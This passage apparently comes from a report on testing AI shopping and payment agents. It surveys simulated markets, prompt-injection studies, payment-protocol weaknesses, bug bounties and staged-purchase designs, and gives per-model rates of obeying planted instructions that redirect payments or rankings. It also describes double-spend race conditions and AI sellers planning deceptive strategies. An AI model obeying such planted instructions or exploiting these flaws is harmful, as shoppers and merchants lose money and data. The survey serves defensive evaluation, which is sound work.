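Limits on what an agent can do should carry over more easily, because they don't depend on recognising an attack. A spending limit on a shopping agent works like a limit on how many records a hospital's agent can open in an hour. In the scenario with the medical clerk, the rule against opening other patients' files was only a sentence in the agent's instructions, and the tool accepted any patient's number. If the hospital's software had refused every number except the current patient's, an attacker who fooled the agent still couldn't have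 got another patient's file.

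## Marketplaces and payment systems as testbeds

A sector can be a poor leading indicator and still be a good place to test agents. A hospital can learn from fraud against shopping agents only if thieves attack shops first and someone publishes the losses in time. In a test, researchers supply the attacks themselves. They also know how many attacks they made, so they can calculate a success rate, which a bank can't do from its fraud losses.

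Shopping is a practical testbed because purchases are easier to score than most office work. A program can check whether the agent bought the right item from the right seller at a fair price, whereas checking a medical agent's advice usually takes a doctor. Findings from a test shop may not carry over to a hospital, but researchers can find out by repeating the test with a hospital's software and invented patient records. They can also rerun a test with a different agent, which is impossible with a real fraud that has already happened.

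### What a testbed needs

A good testbed needs attackers who adapt, because an agent that withstands a fixed list of tricks may still fall for a new one. The stakes should also be realistic, since people work harder for real money and a model that recognises an artificial situation may be more careful than usual.

Researchers also have to know what the user wanted, which sellers were honest and which pages contained an attack. Otherwise they can't tell a deceived agent from a confused one. They should measure the loss in money or something equally concrete, because if they only count failures, buying a slightly worse television counts the same as emptying a bank account.

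Finally, any harm should be reversible, and everyone who could suffer it should have agreed to the test. A refund undoes a bad purchase but not the disclosure of a home address. The merchant and the banks should agree as well as the shopper, because a disputed payment also costs them money.

No test is likely to meet all six requirements. Realistic stakes are especially hard to combine with reversible harm, because attackers behave most like real thieves when they can keep what they steal.

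### Simulated markets

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulation from Microsoft in which AI agents represent customers and businesses. The customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants certain items and amenities, such as outdoor seating, and a purchase is worth nothing to the customer if any of these is missing. The researchers generated every menu, so they know the best possible purchase and can calculate in dollars how far each agent's purchase fell short of it.

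To test manipulation, the researchers changed how a business described itself. Some descriptions contained invented awards, invented customer reviews or scare stories about competitors, and others contained planted instructions. They then counted how many of three possible payments went to the dishonest business.

| Customers' model | Invented awards and reviews | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
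| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Average of 1.6 payments in the worst case |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Often won every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Clear effect | Often won every payment |

Another model, Qwen3-14B, rarely sent money to dishonest businesses because it rarely managed to pay anyone. An agent can look secure just because it fails at its task, so a test of manipulation should also report how often the agent completes honest purchases.

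Sonnet 4.5 resisted every trick, but in some tests it accepted the first offer every time. Across all models, the rate ranged from 60% to 100%. Taking the first offer does the shopper no harm if the competing offers are equally good. It becomes dangerous once fraudsters know about it, because a fake business can reply instantly while a real one is still checking its stock.

Customers also got less value from their purchases when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three. The loss was 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 using minimal reasoning, and only 4.3% with GPT-4o. A test with three businesses would have missed most of this loss.

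The main weakness of these experiments as a testbed is that their agents don't learn. A dishonest restaurant used the same description however often it failed. Bansal and colleagues suggest adding coordinated attacks and agents that learn from repeated dealings.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lets AI sellers decide for themselves whether to lie, whereas in Microsoft's simulation the researchers chose the lies. Its simulation, TruthMarketTwin, has ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, who trade for ten rounds. Sellers choose whether to make good or poor items and how to advertise them. Buyers see the advertised quality and the seller's ratings, and learn the real quality only after paying.

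In a second version of the market, sellers can back their claims with a deposit, which is $8 for an item advertised as good. A deceived buyer can pay $1 to challenge the claim and then receives the deposit.

| What happens | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Good item sold as good | $4 | $4 |
| Poor item sold as poor | $1 | $1 |
| Poor item sold as good | $6 | −$4 |
| Poor item sold as good, buyer claims the deposit | −$2 | $3 |

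If buyers challenge a share p of false claims backed by a deposit, a dishonest seller's expected profit on each false claim is $6 − $8p. This is less than the $4 profit from selling honestly when p is more than one quarter, so deposits can deter cheating even if most victims never complain.

Over five runs of each version, deposits reduced the average number of counterfeit sales from 45.8 to 14.0, or from about 13% of sales to 3%. Sellers' total profit rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled.

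The researchers also asked the sellers about their plans. In the version without deposits, every seller intended to exploit the final rounds, when bad ratings would no longer matter, and 63.4% intended to return under a new identity to escape bad ratings. Actual cheating was much less common.

Lei and colleagues describe the cheating as autonomous, which is debatable. The sellers had instructions to maximise profit and explicit permission to advertise any quality, regardless of the real one. Bad ratings also did little harm to their profits, because buyers had enough money to buy everything on sale and did so. A purely profit-seeking seller in the version without deposits would have cheated on every sale, so a counterfeit rate of 13% is surprisingly low.

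The results also depended heavily on the setup. In further tests, sellers could message each other and faced financial pressure, such as higher platform fees. Even without deposits, average counterfeit sales in these tests fell below 10 per run, a larger drop than deposits had produced in the original test. Deposits made little difference during a simulated price war, when counterfeit sales averaged 8.0 with them and 9.8 without.

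*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tests newer models against a fraudster that can escape bad ratings. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers, which run on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A single AI fraudster runs several of the sellers. When one of them gets too many bad ratings, the fraudster replaces it with a new identity that starts with a good score.

When the fraudster controlled three of the twelve sellers, it took less than 5% of the revenue. When it controlled nine, its share rose to between 10% and 17%, still far below its 75% share of the sellers. But bids also fell from about 10 per round to 6, so buyers protected themselves partly by buying less, which a count of fraudulent sales would not show.

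In a companion test with no fraudster, five competing firms set their own prices for the same product. When Gemini 3 Flash ran the firms, they undercut each other until an average of 87% went bankrupt. All of them survived under the same conditions when Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran them. Chargebacks and fraud reports would give no warning of this kind of failure.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) came closer to using attackers who adapt. In its simulated market, 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 barter three goods. Each agent makes one good, losing one point per unit made, and gains three points for each unit it consumes of the other two. An agent offered a trade can accept it, refuse it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. The market runs for 200 rounds, and saboteurs join at three different times until there are 16 of them.

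Ng and Shen first tried eight sets of rules against simple saboteurs programmed to cheat. Honest agents did best when they could use a neutral mediator, which guaranteed delivery if both sides handed the trade over to it. They averaged 1,556 points each, compared with 1,209 when they could only communicate.

The researchers then replaced the simple saboteurs with ones driven by a language model. They wrote six versions of the model's instructions, learning from the failures of each. The most effective version reduced the honest agents' average by 13.3%, to 1,350 points. Its saboteurs mixed true statements about past trades with accusations nobody could check, and made many tempting offers they wouldn't honour. In the first 50 rounds of the attack, trade between honest agents was 28.5% lower than with the simple saboteurs.

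The 13.3% fall is relative to a market with simple saboteurs, not one without any, and it comes from a single run. The first version of the instructions raised the honest agents' average by 14%, possibly because its clumsy saboteurs gave them more chances to trade. Since an attack can raise the score that much, one run can't establish that better attacks caused the 13.3% fall. Ng and Shen conclude that attackers can damage the mediated market but not break it, but six sets of instructions on one model are weak evidence that no attacker could.

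### Valid payments for the wrong purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed statements called mandates. They prove what the shopper approved, but not that the agent had good reasons for choosing it.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a working AP2 shopping system and attacked it. In every trial, the user asked for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials with honest product descriptions, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. When the researchers planted an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of those, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request.

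The test measured rankings, so a careful shopper could still have chosen another pair. A shopper who trusted the top result would have approved the basket and signed the payment. Every signature would be genuine, although the seller had manipulated the choice. In a dispute, the mandates could count against the shopper.

The researchers also played a dishonest user who tried to obtain another customer's stored details. The system exposed sensitive data in two of ten trials and partly attempted to retrieve it in three more.

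Ten trials leave a lot of uncertainty. At 95% confidence, ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate as low as 69%, and two out of ten with a rate between about 3% and 56%. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a more robust model might do much better. But no model could fix the gap in the protocol, because a signature added after a decision can't protect it.

Other weaknesses lie in the software that connects agents to payment services. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) reports 33 of them and uses them in a benchmark called AIP-Bench. Of these, 14 are in AP2, 8 in Fetch.ai's uAgents framework, and 11 in CoralOS, which coordinates groups of agents.

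Louck calls these weaknesses structural, meaning an attacker can exploit them whatever model the agent uses. For example, CoralOS gets the destination for a payment from a remote server without checking whose account it is. It also puts a secret access code in web addresses, which end up in logs that other people may be able to read.

Some payment software checks that money is available and marks it as spent in two separate steps, so two simultaneous requests can both pass the check and spend the same money. In a test with two server processes, the same money was spent twice in 30% of trials when the gap between the steps was 0.1 milliseconds and 57% when it was 2 milliseconds. With perfectly synchronised requests, it happened every time.

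Louck describes the three platforms as production systems and reports a 100% success rate in live tests, but the AP2 findings concern sample code that shows developers how to use the protocol, rather than a payment service with customers. Louck tested only one of the 14 AP2 findings on a running system and established the other 13 by analysing the code. Google's reward programme for security reports declined the AP2 findings because of the tier it gives the software. No real money moved in any of the experiments, on AP2 or the other platforms. One of the 33 weaknesses reported across the three platforms is a combination of three others.

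AIP-Bench can also measure defences. Louck built a filter that sits between agents and the services they use. It blocked most of the attacks in the evaluation without blocking any of 10,000 harmless requests, although it could only warn about access codes in web addresses. Another 14 weaknesses were in parts of the software that the filter couldn't inspect. Fraud losses would rarely allow such a clean comparison, because thieves change their methods while companies improve their defences.

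Louck separately tested whether models followed instructions to send money to an attacker's account when those instructions appeared in a dishonest description of a payment service. Each model saw the description 180 times, in three wordings.

| Model | Share of trials in which it chose the attacker's account |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
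| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked the planted shoes first every time, also failed here every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro never failed, which suggests that the ranking result reflects the model more than AP2. A company choosing an agent also can't assume that cheap models are more vulnerable, since Claude 3 Haiku is small and never obeyed the attack texts. But those texts were fixed, so a score of 0% doesn't show that a model would withstand an attacker who kept rewriting them.

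Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the newest model in Louck's test, and *Agent Bazaar* also included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. TruthMarketTwin, the barter market and the AP2 shop each used a single older model. None of the six studies tested Claude Fable 5.1, which did far better than its predecessor on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. Cost is hardly an obstacle to repeating these tests, since Louck's 1,440 trials cost 72 cents in total. Until someone does, the success rates for GPT-4o and similar models are a poor guide to current agents, though the structural weaknesses will last until someone fixes the software.

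### Tests on real products

A company can invite outsiders to attack its live agent and pay them for what they find, as in Gray Swan's bug bounty for complete agent products. Participants can adapt, and they attack the software that customers use. But they mostly report attacks that worked, so a bounty can reveal weaknesses without reliably measuring how often attacks succeed. It also covers only what the sponsor is willing to pay for, as Google's response to Louck shows.

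Researchers can also stage purchases using their own accounts, cards and shop. They might plant an instruction on a product page, send a real agent there with an ordinary request, and refund themselves afterwards. They know what the agent should have bought, and no stranger should lose money. They have to block outside visitors from the shop, or somebody else's agent might obey the instruction.

The agent's provider, the payment company and the bank should agree to a test period in advance. They can do this without learning which orders are tests, so they don't treat those orders differently. If 1,000 attacks of the same kind all fail, the true success rate is probably below 0.3%. With $5 products, such a test would tie up about $5,000, and most of the money would come back.

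According to Vorniceanu (2025), Riskified ran a similar but much smaller test, in which its staff placed a deliberately suspicious order through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, OpenAI and Stripe's checkout system for agents. They used a new fake email address, a debit card with the wrong billing address, a disguised location and a mismatched delivery address. The payment went through without an extra check. They then placed an order on the same merchant's ordinary website, which declined it and blocked the account.

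This was a single demonstration by a company that sells fraud protection. Two equally strict routes would still sometimes disagree by chance, and each would be equally likely to be the one that accepted the order, so one disagreement is weak evidence that the routes differ. Five disagreements in the same direction would be much better evidence, since equally strict routes would all five times favour a particular one with a probability of only 1 in 32 (about 3%). The website may also have applied more scrutiny because Riskified's staff had just placed another order there. A proper test would use many pairs of orders in random sequence, with new details each time and several merchants.

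The dishonest party was also the buyer, so the demonstration tested the merchant's fraud checks, not the agent's resistance to deception.

A provider could also release an agent gradually, starting with 1,000 volunteers who can spend at most $10 each and raising the limit if losses stay low. At the initial limit, the volunteers could lose no more than $10,000 in total payments.

A low limit also discourages thieves, which makes the trial less informative. In the earlier example of a fake shop, a $10 limit would cut the thief's expected takings from 60 cents per agent visit to 10 cents, so he would need 20,000 visits to break even instead of about 3,300. A month without thefts might only mean that nobody tried. The provider should therefore use its own test accounts to attack the agent before raising the limit.

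| | Simulated market | Bug bounty | Staged purchases | Gradual release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adaptive attackers** | Only if researchers add them | Yes | If the testers keep changing their attacks | Yes, once theft pays |
| **Realistic stakes** | No | Prizes | The testers' own money | Customers' money, up to the limit |
| **Known truth** | Yes | For reported attacks | Yes | Only partly |
| **Measurable loss** | In simulated money or points | Rarely | Yes | Yes, if customers notice |
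| **Reversible harm** | No real harm | Depends on the rules | Mostly | Payments often, leaks never |
| **Consent** | No outsiders affected | Company and participants | Testers and the companies involved | Customers, but perhaps not merchants |

It makes sense to start with simulations, which can show cheaply that an agent is unsafe. Staged purchases and a bounty can then test the finished product before customers' money is at risk.

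### Who pays for the experiment

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose in *Distributional AGI Safety* that markets of agents be red-teamed for as long as they operate. Their concerns go well beyond shopping fraud. They argue that many limited agents working together could reach artificial general intelligence, the ability to do any task that humans routinely do, before any single agent does. Tests of individual agents could miss dangers that appear only when agents trade and cooperate, so the researchers want people and specialised AI systems to attack whole groups of agents. The market's operators would immediately fix any weakness this revealed and, if necessary, stop the agents from trading.

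Tomašev and colleagues propose experimenting in a separate market rather than on ordinary shoppers. It would be isolated from the open internet and real financial systems, or connected to them only through monitored channels. A person would check payments and other actions before they affected the outside world. They acknowledge that complete isolation makes a market less realistic, and that human checks may become impractical when very many agents are acting.

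Tests in real shops would be more realistic, but they could cost other people money. Riskified's *Who owns the risk when AI pays?* criticizes the Agentic Commerce Protocol for giving merchants only basic information about an order while leaving their financial liability unchanged. Ionescu, writing for The Paypers, warns of more false declines and describes how a single hijacked profile connected to an agent could lead to fraudulent purchases at dozens of stores. Volunteers in a trial can consent to risking their own money, but not the stores'.

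This objection rules out secretly planting attacks where ordinary shoppers' agents will find them. It is much weaker against staged purchases, in which researchers risk their own money and the companies involved have agreed. The objection also applies to companies that launch agents without a trial, because their customers and merchants would face the same weaknesses with no spending cap and perhaps with nobody recording the failures.

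The company that expects to profit from the agent should therefore pay for the trial. Tomašev and colleagues suggest insurance with premiums based on risk, and deposits that can go to the victims if an agent acts maliciously or negligently. In the trial with 1,000 volunteers, the provider could set aside $10,000 for lost payments and more for merchants' dispute fees. Compensation can't undo a leak of personal information, so any test that might cause one should use invented customers.
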